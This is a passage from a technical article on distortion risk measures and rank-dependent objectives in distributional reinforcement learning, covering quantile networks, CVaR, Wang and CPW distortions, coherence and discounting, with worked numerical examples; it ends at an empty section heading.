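# Distortion risk measures and rank-dependent objectives in distributional reinforcement learning

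## Returns, quantiles and distorted expectations

In distributional reinforcement learning, an agent learns the whole probability distribution of its future reward, whereas most reinforcement learning methods learn only the average. A distortion risk measure reduces this distribution to a single number by averaging over it with altered probabilities, so that bad outcomes, or good ones, get more weight than their actual probability. An agent that ranks its options by this distorted average can act cautiously or boldly without any change to its rewards. Decision theorists call such objectives rank-dependent because the weight on an outcome depends on its rank from worst to best.

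Research on return distributions and research on distorted expectations developed separately. Researchers wrote about the distribution of returns as early as 1973, usually for a specific purpose such as controlling risk. *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning* (Bellemare, Dabney and Munos, 2017) argued for learning the distribution routinely, and *Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Bellemare, Dabney and Rowland, 2023) was the first full textbook on the subject. Distorted expectations come from insurance mathematics and from economics, where Menahem Yaari proposed them in 1987 as an alternative to expected utility. *Implicit Quantile Networks for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Dabney, Ostrovski and colleagues, 2018) combined the two. Its agent, the implicit quantile network (IQN), learns the return distribution and can choose actions using any distorted expectation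 of it. Recent work such as *Preference-Augmented Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Navigation* (2026) still builds on IQN.

### Returns and the Bellman equation

The usual model of an agent acting over time is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a probability for each next state given the current state and action, a reward (possibly random) at each step, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the current state and action settle these probabilities, whatever happened before. A policy is a rule for picking an action in each state. An agent that follows one collects rewards R₀, R₁, R₂ and so on, and the return is their discounted sum:

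Z = R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward of 100 three steps ahead adds 72.9 to the return. Some papers, including *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes* (Marthe, Garivier and Vernade, 2023), drop the discount and end every episode after a fixed number of steps. With or without discounting, a larger return is better.

Ordinary reinforcement learning estimates Q(s, a), the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. The Bellman equation ties each such value to the values one step later:

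Q(s, a) = E[R] + γ E[Q(S′, A′)]

Here S′ is the next state and A′ the next action. The equation lets an agent learn from single steps: it takes the reward it has just received, adds the discounted estimate for the place where it landed, and moves its old estimate towards the sum. The distributional version removes the expectations:

Z(s, a) = R + γ Z(S′, A′), where "=" means that both sides have the same distribution

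On the right-hand side, the reward, the next state and action, and the return that follows from there are all random. Suppose an action gives a certain reward of 5 and leads to a state from which the return is −100 or 200 with equal chance. With γ = 0.9, discounting turns those returns into −90 and 180, and adding the reward makes them −85 and 185. The mean is 50, as in the ordinary equation, but the distributional equation also keeps the spread. This spread comes from chance in the environment, and Z does not include the agent's ignorance of how the environment works.

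Bellemare and colleagues proved that, for a fixed policy, each application of the distributional equation reduces the largest remaining error to at most γ times its previous value. They measured error by the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly the amount of probability that must be moved to turn one distribution into the other, multiplied by how far it moves. Repeated application therefore converges to the true return distribution from any starting guess.

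When the agent also improves its policy by switching to the action with the highest mean, the means still converge to the optimal values, but the full return distributions may not. In one counterexample, the agent chooses between a sure 0 and a gamble that pays 1 + ε or −1 + ε with equal probability, where ε is small and positive. The gamble is better by ε on average, but if the agent underrates it by 2ε, it picks the sure 0. It then passes a certain 0 back to the previous state instead of a coin flip between roughly 1 and −1. The error of 2ε becomes an error of 1 in the distribution, although the mean changes by only ε.

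### How a network learns quantiles

A return distribution can have any shape, but a program has to represent it with finitely many numbers. *Near Minimax Rates for Quantile Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes categorical and quantile representations as the two main ways to do this. C51, the agent from the 2017 paper, is categorical. As *Plasticine* (2025) explains, the designer fixes a set of evenly spaced possible returns between a chosen minimum and maximum, and a network outputs a probability for each. Rewards and discounting shift returns away from these fixed values, so the algorithm has to project its target back onto them before comparing it with the prediction.

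The quantile approach fixes the probabilities and learns the returns, so the range of returns does not have to be guessed in advance. For each level u between 0 and 1, the quantile function F⁻¹(u) gives the smallest return z for which the probability of getting z or less is at least u. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression* (Dabney, Rowland and colleagues, 2017) introduced QR-DQN, an agent whose network outputs N returns θ₁, …, θ_N for every action. Each return is assigned probability 1/N, and θᵢ estimates the quantile at the midpoint level τᵢ = (2i − 1)/2N.

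Training uses quantile regression, an old method from statistics. Let δ be the target minus the estimate. The loss at level τ is

ℓ(δ) = δ · (τ − 1{δ < 0})

where 1{δ < 0} equals 1 if the estimate is too high and 0 otherwise. An underestimate costs τ per unit of error and an overestimate costs 1 − τ. (The prose of the QR-DQN paper swaps these two weights, though its formula is right; Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, gives them correctly.) At τ = 0.1 an overestimate is nine times as expensive as an equal underestimate, so the estimate sinks until only a tenth of the targets fall below it, which is what a 0.1-quantile is. In its simplest form the resulting update is

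θᵢ ← θᵢ + step size × (τᵢ − 1{R + γz′ < θᵢ})

with z′ a return sampled from the current estimate for the next state.

For example, an agent might have estimates of −40, 10, 60 and 120 for four quantiles with midpoint levels 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875. It receives a reward of 10, samples z′ = 50 and uses γ = 0.9, so the target is 10 + 45 = 55. The step size is 8. The first two estimates are below the target and rise by 8 × 0.125 = 1 and 8 × 0.375 = 3. The other two are above it and change by 8 × (0.625 − 1) = −3 and 8 × (0.875 − 1) = −1. The new estimates are −39, 13, 57 and 119. Each change depends on whether the target is above or below the estimate, but not on how far away it is. QR-DQN instead compares every current quantile with every quantile of the next state, and it replaces the sharp corner of the loss at zero with a smooth curve (the "quantile Huber loss"), which suits neural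 networks better.

On 57 Atari games, QR-DQN reached a median score of 211% of the human baseline, compared with 178% for C51. Both agents chose actions by mean return, so these results are evidence for learning distributions but do not test the effect of distorting them. IQN made distortion easy because its network takes the level τ as an input and returns the quantile at that level, so the agent can evaluate any part of the distribution when it acts.

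The quantile approximation introduces error, which is largest in the tails. Marthe and colleagues showed that if returns span a range of width Δ, representing them by N quantiles at each of H steps leads to a Wasserstein error of at most HΔ/(2N). A distorted average can multiply that error by up to the steepest slope of the distortion function, which is 10 for an average over the worst tenth of outcomes. In a 70-step test with 1,000 quantiles, the actual error of the distribution was about half the bound. More quantiles help, but *Near Minimax Rates* notes that they also add parameters to estimate and move the outermost levels closer to 0 and 1, where data are thin. *Statistical Efficiency and Inference of Quantile Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the statistical foundations of these methods as still underdeveloped, despite their wide use.

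### One gamble, several values

Suppose an action ends the episode with a return of −100 or 200, each with probability one half. The mean is 50, so an agent that maximises expected return would take this gamble over any sure return below 50.

In expected utility theory, the value of a gamble is E[U(Z)], where the utility function U gives the worth of each outcome. If U is concave, so that it flattens as returns grow, the agent is cautious. Take an even chance of losing 100 or winning 200, with U(z) = √(z + 100). The loss has utility 0 and the win about 17.3, so the expected utility is about 8.7, the same as for a sure loss of 25. The agent would therefore accept a certain loss of up to 25 to avoid a gamble that gains 50 on average.

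A distorted expectation leaves the outcomes alone and changes the weights. It uses a distortion function g, which rises from 0 to 1 as its argument does, and applies it to cumulative probability counted from the worst outcome upward:

ρ_g(Z) = ∫₀¹ F⁻¹(u) dg(u)

The term dg(u) weights each interval of quantile levels by the increase in g across it. If g(u) = u, the result is the mean. If g(u) = 1 − (1 − u)², then g(0.5) = 0.75, so the worse half of the distribution gets weight 0.75 and the better half 0.25. The gamble is then worth 0.75 × (−100) + 0.25 × 200 = −25.

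Buchak (2017), in *Precis of Risk and Rationality*, reaches the same value by starting from the worst outcome and adding weighted improvements. The agent is sure of at least −100 and has a chance p = 0.5 of gaining 300 more. A risk function r(p) sets the weight on that gain. With r(p) = p², the weight is 0.25 and the value is −100 + 0.25 × 300 = −25. Buchak's own example is a choice between a steady job with utility 4 and a start-up with four possible outcomes. The start-up has a slightly higher expected utility, 4.01. Under r(p) = p², its value falls to 3.10, because most of its appeal lies in improvements that are less than certain.

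Conditional value at risk (CVaR) at level α is the average return over the worst fraction α of outcomes. It is the distorted expectation with g(u) = min(u/α, 1). At level 0.5, the CVaR of this gamble is −100 because the win gets no weight.

The square-root utility and the squared risk function agreed on −25, and for these two outcomes they would agree at any probability of winning. But their values differ if 500 is added to both outcomes, so that the gamble pays 400 or 700. The distorted expectation rises by exactly 500, to 475, which is still 75 below the mean. The expected-utility agent now treats the gamble as equal to a sure 541, only 9 below the mean, because the square root is nearly straight over that range. *Robust Optimization of Rank-Dependent Models with Uncertain Probabilities* (2025) explains that the distortion captures attitude to risk, while the utility function captures attitude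 to wealth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) illustrates the difference with two coffee drinkers who both prefer one sure cup to a coin flip between none and two. One cannot tolerate a second cup, while the other would enjoy it just as much as the first but will not risk a guaranteed cup for it.

Rank-dependent utility, which John Quiggin introduced in 1982, has room for both attitudes. It applies the distortion to utilities:

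∫₀¹ U(F⁻¹(u)) dg(u)

With the square-root utility and r(p) = p² together, our gamble is worth 0.25 × 17.3 ≈ 4.3 units of utility, the same as a sure −81.25, so two moderate kinds of caution combine into a severe one. Expected utility is the special case in which g(u) = u, and the distorted expectation is the case in which U is the identity. Buchak proposes risk-weighted expected utility, which has the same form, as a theory of rational choice. The comparison with normative decision theory covers the axioms that separate these theories.

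### The relations between g, β and r

Reinforcement learning papers often specify a distortion by a third function, the sampling map β. To estimate a distorted expectation, IQN draws levels τ uniformly between 0 and 1, feeds each through β, looks up the quantiles at the levels β(τ), and averages them. For CVaR, as *Quantile Geometry Regularization for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes, β(τ) = ατ, so every draw lands in the worst share α. The three functions carry the same information:

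β = g⁻¹, r(p) = 1 − g(1 − p), ρ_g(Z) = E[F⁻¹(β(τ))]

Where g has a flat stretch, as it does for CVaR, β(τ) is the lowest level at which g reaches τ.

| Objective | g(u) | β(τ) | r(p) | Value of the gamble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | u | τ | p | 50 |
| Squared risk function | 1 − (1 − u)² | 1 − √(1 − τ) | p² | −25 |
| CVaR at level 0.5 | min(2u, 1) | τ/2 | max(0, 2p − 1) | −100 |

A pessimistic distortion has a concave g but a convex β and a convex r. Papers differ in which of these functions they use, and the same letter can mean different functions in different papers. *Risk Apportionment* (2017) distorts the probability accumulated from the lowest outcome up, as g does here, whereas the g in *Aggregate then evaluate* (2025) distorts the probability of exceeding an outcome, so it corresponds to r here. Copying a formula from one convention to the other without converting it can make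 a risk-averse agent risk-seeking.

The designer of a risk-sensitive agent first chooses which random quantity to distort: the reward of a single step, the remaining return, or the return of the whole episode. The designer then chooses the distortion function and its strength, decides whether to apply the measure once from the start or again at every step, and picks an algorithm that optimises the resulting objective. The designer must also decide how the agent explores and whether to count its epistemic uncertainty as risk. Finally, the designer decides how to test whether the trained agent has the intended attitude to risk.

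## Choosing the random variable to distort

The same distortion function can rank two policies in opposite orders, depending on which random variable it is applied to. In a two-step task without discounting, suppose policy Q earns the rewards (0, 10) or (10, 0) with equal probability, and policy R earns 4 at each step. Q's return is always 10 and R's is always 8, so the CVaRs of their returns at level 0.5 are also 10 and 8. If the designer instead pools individual rewards across steps and episodes, half of Q's rewards are 0, so its CVaR at the same level is 0, while R's is 4.

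The choice makes no difference to an agent that maximises the mean. If the pool gives step t the weight (1 − γ)γᵗ, the mean pooled reward is (1 − γ) times the expected return, so both rank policies the same way. With a distortion, the ranking can change because pooling separates rewards from the same episode. Each 0 that Q earns is accompanied by a 10, but pooling puts the 0 in the tail without the 10. Under a pessimistic distortion, the pooled value is therefore never higher than the value of the episode's average reward. For Q, the two values are 0 and 5, and for R, both are 4.

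### Whole episodes and single steps

The return is the right variable to distort when gains and losses at different steps offset each other, so that 10 now and 0 later is as good as the reverse. Single rewards matter when somebody has to survive, or answer for, each step. *Risk-Averse Trust Region Optimization for Reward-Volatility Reduction* (Bisi, Sabbioni et al., 2019) gives the example of a trading desk, where a long-term investor may look only at the profit at the end of the year, but a bank checks its positions daily. A price that ends the day where it began may also have moved a lot in between.

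One proposal is to penalise reward volatility, which is the variance of the pooled single-step reward. The proposal includes a deterministic example in which two policies alternate between gains and losses that cancel after discounting, but one policy's swings are ten times as large. The variance of the return is 0 for both, while the reward volatilities are 1/γ and 100/γ. If the policy with the larger swings earns even slightly more, an agent that penalises return variance always picks it, whereas the choice of an agent that penalises volatility depends on the size of the penalty.

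Bisi and colleagues also proved that the variance of the return is at most the reward volatility divided by (1 − γ)². Low volatility therefore guarantees low return variance, but only loosely, since the bound at γ = 0.99 is 10,000 times the volatility. Return variance can still be low when volatility is high, as the deterministic example shows.

Zhang, Liu and Whiteson (2020), in *Mean-Variance Policy Iteration for Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, used this bound to treat volatility as a stand-in for return variance. Estimating the gradient of return variance involves squared returns of whole episodes, which are very noisy, whereas volatility needs only squared single rewards. Their method alternates between two steps. It measures the current policy's average reward y, and then trains any ordinary algorithm on the modified reward

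r − λr² + 2λry

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. They tested it on eight simulated robot tasks with small random disturbances added to every action, and scored each agent by the mean minus the variance of its episode returns. It beat TD3, a standard algorithm that maximises mean return, on six of the eight. On one task (Hopper) the variance fell by 71% and the mean by only 3%. On three others the variance fell by 88–98%, but the mean return also fell by 44–55%. Earlier methods that penalised return variance directly learned almost nothing on these tasks, with one exception.

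Luo, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *An Alternative to Variance*, showed where substituting reward volatility for return variance fails. In their maze, each step gives a reward of −1 and reaching the goal gives a positive reward. A short route crosses a square with a random reward, and a slightly longer route has no randomness. The longer route's return has zero variance for any goal reward, but its reward volatility rises from 10 to about 36.4 when the goal reward rises from 10 to 20, so a larger goal reward makes the safe route look riskier. The modified reward makes this worse. With λ = 0.1 and a goal reward of 20, the squared term subtracts 40, and early in training y is often negative, which lowers the reward further. In their experiments, the agent stopped going to the goal.

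Pooled CVaR fails in the same maze for a different reason. The volatility figures match a route with ten rewards of −1 and one goal reward. The worst half of those eleven rewards consists entirely of −1s, so the CVaR at level 0.5 is −1 whether the goal reward is 10, 20 or 1,000. Per-step measures seem to suit tasks with small rewards at every step, such as walking or trading, much better than tasks with one large reward at the end. Luo and colleagues instead penalised the Gini deviation of the whole return, defined as half the average gap between two independent draws of the return. With a penalty weight of 1, the resulting objective equals the distorted expectation with r(p) = p².

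Some tasks have no end, and their undiscounted return may be infinite. There the long-run distribution of single rewards is the natural thing to distort. Rojas and Lee (2024), in *Burning RED*, optimised its CVaR using the identity

CVaR at level α = max over y of E[y − max(y − R, 0)/α]

The best y is the α-quantile of the reward. If the agent knew y, it would only need to optimize the ordinary average of a modified reward, so their algorithm learns y alongside the policy. Methods for the CVaR of a discounted return usually need a running record of past reward, but this algorithm does not. *A Differential Perspective on Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Rojas and Lee, 2025) then introduced the first algorithms that learn the whole long-run distribution of the per-step reward.

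A designer can also distort the remaining return afresh at every step, which leads to the nested objectives discussed under time consistency.

### A separate cost signal

A designer who combines reward and harm into one return assumes that enough reward makes up for any harm. Suppose policy A always earns 5 and does no damage. Policy B earns 10 without damage half the time, and otherwise earns 30 while doing damage worth 20. B's net return is always 10, so it beats A under every distortion function. If the designer records damage separately, the average damage over the worst half of outcomes is 20 for B and 0 for A.

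A separate cost is better when the harm falls on people who do not share in the reward, or when no way of converting harm into reward seems defensible. The designer then has to decide how much reward the agent may give up to reduce the cost, usually by setting a limit. If the limit applies only to the average cost, severe harm can still occur. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that when developers cap a language model's expected harmfulness, many very safe answers can offset a few severely harmful ones. Distorting the cost to put extra weight on its highest values addresses this problem.

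### Starting states and prompts

Episodes often start in different states, and a risk measure applied to "the return" usually covers that variation too. *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (2025) notes that a decision process with a random starting state is equivalent to one with a fixed starting state if the possible states are discrete. The draw of the original starting state becomes the first random event of the episode.

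This can make the objective useless for most starting states. Suppose a language model receives two prompts equally often. Its answers to the hard prompt always score 2, and its answers to the easy prompt score 8 or 10 with equal chance. The worst half of all scores comes entirely from the hard prompt, so the pooled CVaR at level 0.5 is 2. It would still be 2 if answers to the easy prompt always scored 9, or if they scored 3 or 15 with equal chance. Computing CVaR for each prompt and then averaging instead gives (2 + 8)/2 = 5 for the original answers, 5.5 when the easy prompt always scores 9, and 2.5 when it scores 3 or 15.

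Liu, Wu and colleagues use this per-prompt objective. Their outcome is the score from a reward model (a network trained on human preferences), minus a penalty for drifting from the original language model. Keeping prompts apart also makes sense because people usually supply preferences by comparing answers to the same prompt, so the data provide little evidence about whether an answer scoring 2 on one prompt is really worse than an answer scoring 8 on another. Liu, Liu and Wei (2026) do something similar for finance in *A Noise-Robust Elicit-to-Optimize Framework for Distortion Riskmetrics via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They fix a scenario, such as a market regime, and apply the distortion to losses within it.

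Pooling is still right when the random starting state is part of the risk the objective should capture. A patient may arrive with a mild or a severe form of a disease, and treatment may go well or badly. A treatment policy should arguably weigh both risks together. Pooling also gives the agent a stronger incentive to improve its returns from bad starts when it can. If the model could raise its score on the hard prompt from 2 to 3, the pooled CVaR would rise by 1 and the per-prompt average by only 0.5.

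### Change from a reference point

People often judge a result by how far it is above or below what they had or expected. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published prospect theory in 1979 to describe how people choose. The theory defines outcomes as these gains and losses rather than as final wealth, and it gives a loss more weight than an equal gain.

Subtracting a fixed reference point lowers every policy's distorted expectation by the same amount, so it doesn't change their ranking. The reference matters only if the agent treats gains and losses differently. Suppose losses count double and the probabilities are not distorted. With a reference of 0, the earlier gamble between −100 and 200 is worth ½ × (−200) + ½ × 200 = 0. With a reference of −100 neither outcome is a loss, and with a reference of 200 neither is a gain, so in both cases the gamble is worth as much as a sure return of 50.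 Doubling losses makes the agent more cautious only when the reference lies between the possible outcomes, so a designer who models loss aversion has to justify the reference as well as the weight on losses.

A reference can also enter through the training rewards. Liu, Liu and Wei measure the final loss against starting wealth, which by itself would not affect the ranking of policies. But their algorithm also penalizes the agent at each intermediate step for any shortfall below starting wealth, and it adds these penalties to the final objective. The penalties are intended to guide learning, but they also count against a policy whose wealth falls below the starting level and then recovers.

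If the outcome is the agent's return minus the market's return in the same episode, the benchmark varies with chance, so subtracting it can change how even a plain distorted expectation ranks policies. An agent that copies the market then has no risk by this measure, even in a crash. This suits a fund manager whose clients compare funds, but not a client who needs the money.

### Discounting

Discounting also determines which episodes count as the worst. Suppose half of all episodes bring an immediate loss of 8, and the other half bring a loss of 20 ten steps later. Without discounting, the episodes with late losses are the worst half, but γ = 0.9 shrinks those losses to about 7, so the episodes with early losses become the worst half. Designers often set γ below 1 to stabilize training, not because they think late accidents matter less, but in a risk-sensitive agent this can remove late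 accidents from the tail.

*Decoupling Time and Risk* (Moghimi, Coache and Ku, 2026) presents a framework for choosing the discount function and the risk measure separately. The weight on a reward t steps ahead can be any function that starts at 1 and never increases. One option is the hyperbolic function 1/(1 + kt), which economists and psychologists use to describe impatience. With k = 1, the first step of delay halves a reward's weight, while the tenth reduces the remaining weight by only about 9%. Someone with such preferences may choose $1 today over $1.10 tomorrow, but prefer $1.10 in 366 days to $1 in 365. To carry out the plan that looks best at the start, the agent has to keep track of the time as well as its reward so far.

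Their first example is a grid with six possible destinations, each with its own delay and payoff. They compared the mean with an entropic risk measure, −(1/β) log E[exp(−βZ)]. This is a form of expected utility and not a distorted expectation, and larger β makes it more cautious. Every combination of risk measure and discount function led to a different destination:

| Risk measure | Exponential, γ = 0.8 | Hyperbolic, k = 1 |
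|---|---|---|
| Mean | 70 or 0, at step 3 | 40 or 0, at step 1 |
| Entropic, β = 0.5 | 40 or 10, at step 5 | 70 or 20, at step 9 |
| Entropic, β = 1.5 | a sure 20, at step 7 | 40 or 30, at step 11 |

Switching to hyperbolic discounting made the risk-neutral agent choose an earlier payoff and both cautious agents choose a later one. Hyperbolic discounting is steeper over the first few steps and flatter afterwards, so it favours either a quick gamble or a long wait for something safer. The discount function also affects distorted expectations on the same payoffs. CVaR at level 0.5 selects the sure 20 under exponential discounting, but under hyperbolic discounting the sure 20 ties with the 40-or-30 gamble, at 2.5 each.

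Moghimi and colleagues then trained agents to invest towards an early and a late financial goal. When the late goal was worth twice as much, the risk-neutral agent with hyperbolic discounting was considerably more likely to buy the early goal than the one with exponential discounting. The discount function mattered less for risk-averse agents, which tended to secure a goal as soon as they could afford one. On 39 of 50 Atari games, the method beat a variant that ignores how hyperbolic preferences shift over time, and the median improvement was 18%. Both agents used the same hyperbolic discount, so this result supports tracking elapsed time when planning but does not test different attitudes to risk.

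Their theory also implies that in long tasks with smooth utility functions, the agent's choices become risk-neutral as time passes, because the discounted rewards still to come are small compared with what it has already collected. With the entropic measure, an agent that ignores risk from step T onwards loses at most βΔ²D²/8, where Δ is the range of a single reward and D is the total discount weight from step T on. With β = 0.5, γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, an agent that ignores risk after 20 steps loses at most about 0.09. With CVaR the change can be more abrupt, and the agent may become indifferent to everything that follows once it has collected enough reward. A risk measure on a heavily discounted return therefore gives little protection late in an episode.

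### Settling the choice

The designer can check the proposed quantity without any training by sorting a batch of finished episodes by it and reading through the worst fraction α. If the people affected would not call these cases the worst, the quantity is wrong, and changing the distortion function will not fix it. The following questions help to find a better quantity.

| Question | What to distort | Symptom of a wrong choice |
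|---|---|---|
| Can a later gain make up for an earlier loss? | If so, the whole return; if not, single rewards | A larger prize at the goal makes the agent avoid it, or returns are steady while interim losses are severe |
| Can reward make up for the harm? | If not, a separate cost | The most harmful episodes have high returns |
| Is the draw of the start part of the risk? | If so, pooled outcomes; if not, outcomes within each start | A few starts fill the tail, and changes in behaviour elsewhere leave the objective unchanged |
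| Do people judge results against a benchmark? | If so, the difference from it, with extra weight on losses if the benchmark is fixed | Moving the reference point changes no decision |
| Is a late disaster as bad as an early one? | If so, a return with little or no discounting | The tail contains different episodes when γ changes |

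## Choosing a distortion function and applying it the right way round

Risk-sensitive agents often use a distortion function from one of four families: CVaR, the Wang transform, power functions and cumulative probability weighting (CPW). Dabney and colleagues listed all four in the IQN paper, and later papers and code libraries reuse their formulas. In the table below, Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function, so Φ⁻¹(0.05) is about −1.64.

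| Family | g(u) | β(τ) | Where the weight goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR at level α | min(u/α, 1) | ατ | Equally over the worst share α, nothing above it |
| Wang, cautious if η < 0 | Φ(Φ⁻¹(u) − η) | Φ(Φ⁻¹(τ) + η) | Falls steadily from worst to best if η < 0, but never reaches zero inside the range |
| Power, cautious | 1 − (1 − u)ⁿ | 1 − (1 − τ)^(1/n) | Up to n times the true probability at the bottom, falling to zero at the top |
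| Power, bold | uⁿ | τ^(1/n) | The mirror image |
| CPW, 0 < c < 1 | u^c / (u^c + (1 − u)^c)^(1/c) | No simple formula, so invert g numerically | Extra weight on both tails, less in the middle |

The Wang parameter η is easy to interpret when returns are normally distributed. The quantile function is then μ + σΦ⁻¹(u), where μ is the mean and σ the standard deviation. Replacing u with β(τ) gives μ + σ(Φ⁻¹(τ) + η), which averages to μ + ησ over τ. With η = −0.85, the distorted value is therefore 0.85 standard deviations below the mean.

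The parameter sign that makes an agent cautious depends on whether a paper defines g or β. *RiskQ* (Shen, Ma and colleagues, 2023) and *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) both define g as Φ(Φ⁻¹(u) + λ), so a positive parameter means caution. IQN defines β, so caution requires a negative parameter. Both conventions are correct, but using the sign from one with the function from the other reverses the agent's attitude to risk.

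The power family is even simpler to interpret. With g(u) = uⁿ, the distorted expectation is the expected best of n independent draws, because the best draw falls in the lowest share u of outcomes only if all n draws do, which has probability uⁿ. Developers maximise the same quantity when they reward a language model for the best of several attempts. The cautious version is the expected worst of n draws. IQN's parameter η corresponds to n = 1 + |η|, and n need not be a whole number. The squared risk function from the first section is the case n = 2. It gave the loss of −100 a weight of 0.75 because two coin flips include at least one loss three quarters of the time.

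CPW comes from the 1992 version of prospect theory. *Policy Gradients for Cumulative Prospect Theory in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) says CPW is meant to capture people's tendency to overestimate the probability of rare events and underestimate that of more certain ones. Dabney and colleagues set c = 0.71, which an earlier study had found to match human subjects most closely.

### Rare disasters separate the families

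Matching these functions on normal returns does not make them equally cautious on other returns. CVaR at level 0.47, Wang with η = −0.85 and the worst of three draws all value a normal return at about 0.85 standard deviations below its mean. But they assign different values to an action that returns −100 with probability 5%, 10 with probability 90% and 60 with probability 5%. The worst outcome gets weight g(0.05) and the best gets 1 − g(0.95).

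| Objective | Weight on −100 | Weight on 60 | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.050 | 0.050 | 7.0 |
| CVaR at level 0.47 | 0.106 | 0 | −1.7 |
| Worst of three | 0.143 | 0.0001 | −5.7 |
| Wang, η = −0.85 | 0.213 | 0.006 | −13.2 |
| CPW, c = 0.71 | 0.106 | 0.139 | 5.2 |

The differences grow as the disaster becomes rarer. If its probability is one in a thousand, CVaR multiplies that probability by 2.1, the worst of three by 3, CPW by 7.3 and Wang by 12.5. If the probability is one in a million, Wang multiplies it by 47 and CPW by 55. CVaR never multiplies a probability by more than 1/α, and the power family never by more than n. Cautious Wang and CPW have no such limit, because their g becomes infinitely steep as u approaches 0. CPW's g also becomes infinitely steep as u approaches 1.

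Unbounded weights make an agent sensitive to rare disasters, but they also make it depend on the quantiles for which it has the least data. They invalidate guarantees that depend on the steepest slope of g, such as the error bound of Marthe and colleagues. *Reinforcement Learning Beyond Expectation* (2021) assumes that its weighting functions have a finite maximum slope, yet it gives CPW as an example. Replacing g with a straight line below some small level restores a finite slope. If the line runs from 0 to g(0.01), Wang with η = −0.85 multiplies probabilities by at most about 7, and g stays concave.

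CVaR is the natural choice when a designer wants to protect a specific share of cases, but it gives the same value to actions that differ only above that share. Like CVaR, the worst of n draws caps the weight on disasters, but it still gives some weight to almost everything else and is easy to explain to non-specialists. The Wang transform suits cases where very rare disasters should dominate the objective and the tail estimates are reliable.

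CPW models human choice and is not consistently risk-averse. Under CPW, the action above has a value of 5.2, below its mean, but the mirror-image action (100 with probability 5%, −10 with probability 90%, −60 with probability 5%) has a value of −0.1, well above its mean of −7. Even when CPW is correctly used as g, it only approximates prospect theory, which accumulates probability from the worst outcome upward for losses but from the best outcome downward for gains. With the same parameter for gains and losses, prospect theory would give each 5% tail a weight of 0.106, whereas a single g gives the upper tail 0.139.

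Instead of picking a family, a designer can try to infer the distortion function from a person's preferences, as Liu and colleagues do before they train their agent. The inferred function does not have to be exact. If it differs from the true one by at most d at every level, the value of any action is off by at most d times the range of its returns. With returns between −100 and 60, an error of 0.02 changes no value by more than 3.2. With returns between −10,000 and 60, the same error could change a value by as much as 201.

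### Coherence and mixtures of CVaRs

Financial mathematicians call a risk measure coherent if it meets four conditions. For returns, these are:

- If one return is at least as high as another in every case, its value is at least as high.
- Adding a sure amount to a return adds the same amount to its value.
- Multiplying a return by a positive number multiplies its value by that number.
- The sum of two returns is worth at least as much as the two returns valued separately.

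Every distorted expectation meets the first three. *Risk-Averse Model Uncertainty for Distributionally Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Queeney and Benosman, 2023) cites the general result that a distorted expectation is coherent if and only if g is concave. CVaR, cautious Wang and the worst of n draws are therefore coherent, while the best of n draws and CPW are not.

Two lottery tickets illustrate CPW's failure. Suppose each pays 100 with probability 5%, and they never win together. CPW values each at 13.9, or 27.7 for the two. Holding both gives a 10% chance of 100, which CPW values at only 21.2. *Reinforcement Learning Beyond Expectation* notes that prospect theory also violates the condition on sure amounts, and attributes both failures to the nonlinear weighting. That explanation is not quite right for sure amounts, since a distorted expectation with a single g always meets the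 condition. Prospect theory violates it because it treats gains and losses separately, and adding a sure amount can turn a loss into a gain.

Coherence also guarantees robustness, because a coherent distorted expectation equals the lowest mean return over a certain set of alternative probability distributions. For CVaR, the set contains every distribution that multiplies no probability by more than 1/α. Maximising CVaR therefore protects an agent against any error in its probabilities up to that size. Queeney and Benosman use this to train agents that stay safe when the environment differs from the training environment. They apply a coherent distortion to uncertainty about the transition probabilities and prove that this is equivalent to planning for the worst case in such a set, so training doesn't require a search for that worst case.

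The distorted expectation of a sum of returns generally differs from the sum of their distorted expectations, unless the returns rise and fall together. When agents in a team each choose their own action, the choices that are best for them individually may therefore be worse for the team. Shen and colleagues illustrate this with the median, which is a distorted expectation whose g jumps from 0 to 1 at u = 0.5. Two agents each choose between action a, which pays 0.25 or 1 with equal chance, and action b, which pays 0 or 100 with equal chance. If we take the lower value when two qualify as the median, a has a median of 0.25 and b has a median of 0, so each agent prefers a. But if the payoffs are independent, the median of the team's total is 100 when both choose b and only 1.25 when both choose a. RiskQ models each quantile of the team's return as a weighted sum of the agents' quantiles at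 the same level. Each agent's best action is then also best for the team, under any distortion. However, the model can only represent teams whose quantiles combine in this way.

A distorted expectation with concave g is called a spectral risk measure, and it is a weighted average of CVaRs at different levels. If g is smooth, the weight on CVaR at level α has density −αg″(α), and the remaining weight, g′(1), goes to the mean. For the worst of n draws, the density is n(n − 1)α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻². With n = 3 this is 6α(1 − α), which is symmetric around one half, so the worst of three draws behaves like a CVaR whose cutoff is spread around one half instead of fixed at a single level.

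*Preference-Augmented Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Navigation* gives each of K fixed quantiles its own weight w₁, …, w_K, which allows more attitudes to risk than a single CVaR level. If the weights never increase from worst to best, the weighted average is a mixture of CVaRs, with weight k(w_k − w_{k+1}) on the CVaR at level k/K, where w_{K+1} = 0. For example, the four quantiles from the first section, −40, 10, 60 and 120, have a weighted average of 11 under weights 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Their CVaRs at levels 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 are −40, −15, 10 and 37.5, and the formula gives these weights 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, which also produce an average of 11. An algorithm that handles the full spectral class, like the one in *Risk-sensitive Actor-Critic with Static Spectral Risk Measures* (2025), therefore lets the designer weight several tail sizes instead of choosing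 one.

### Confusing g with its inverse

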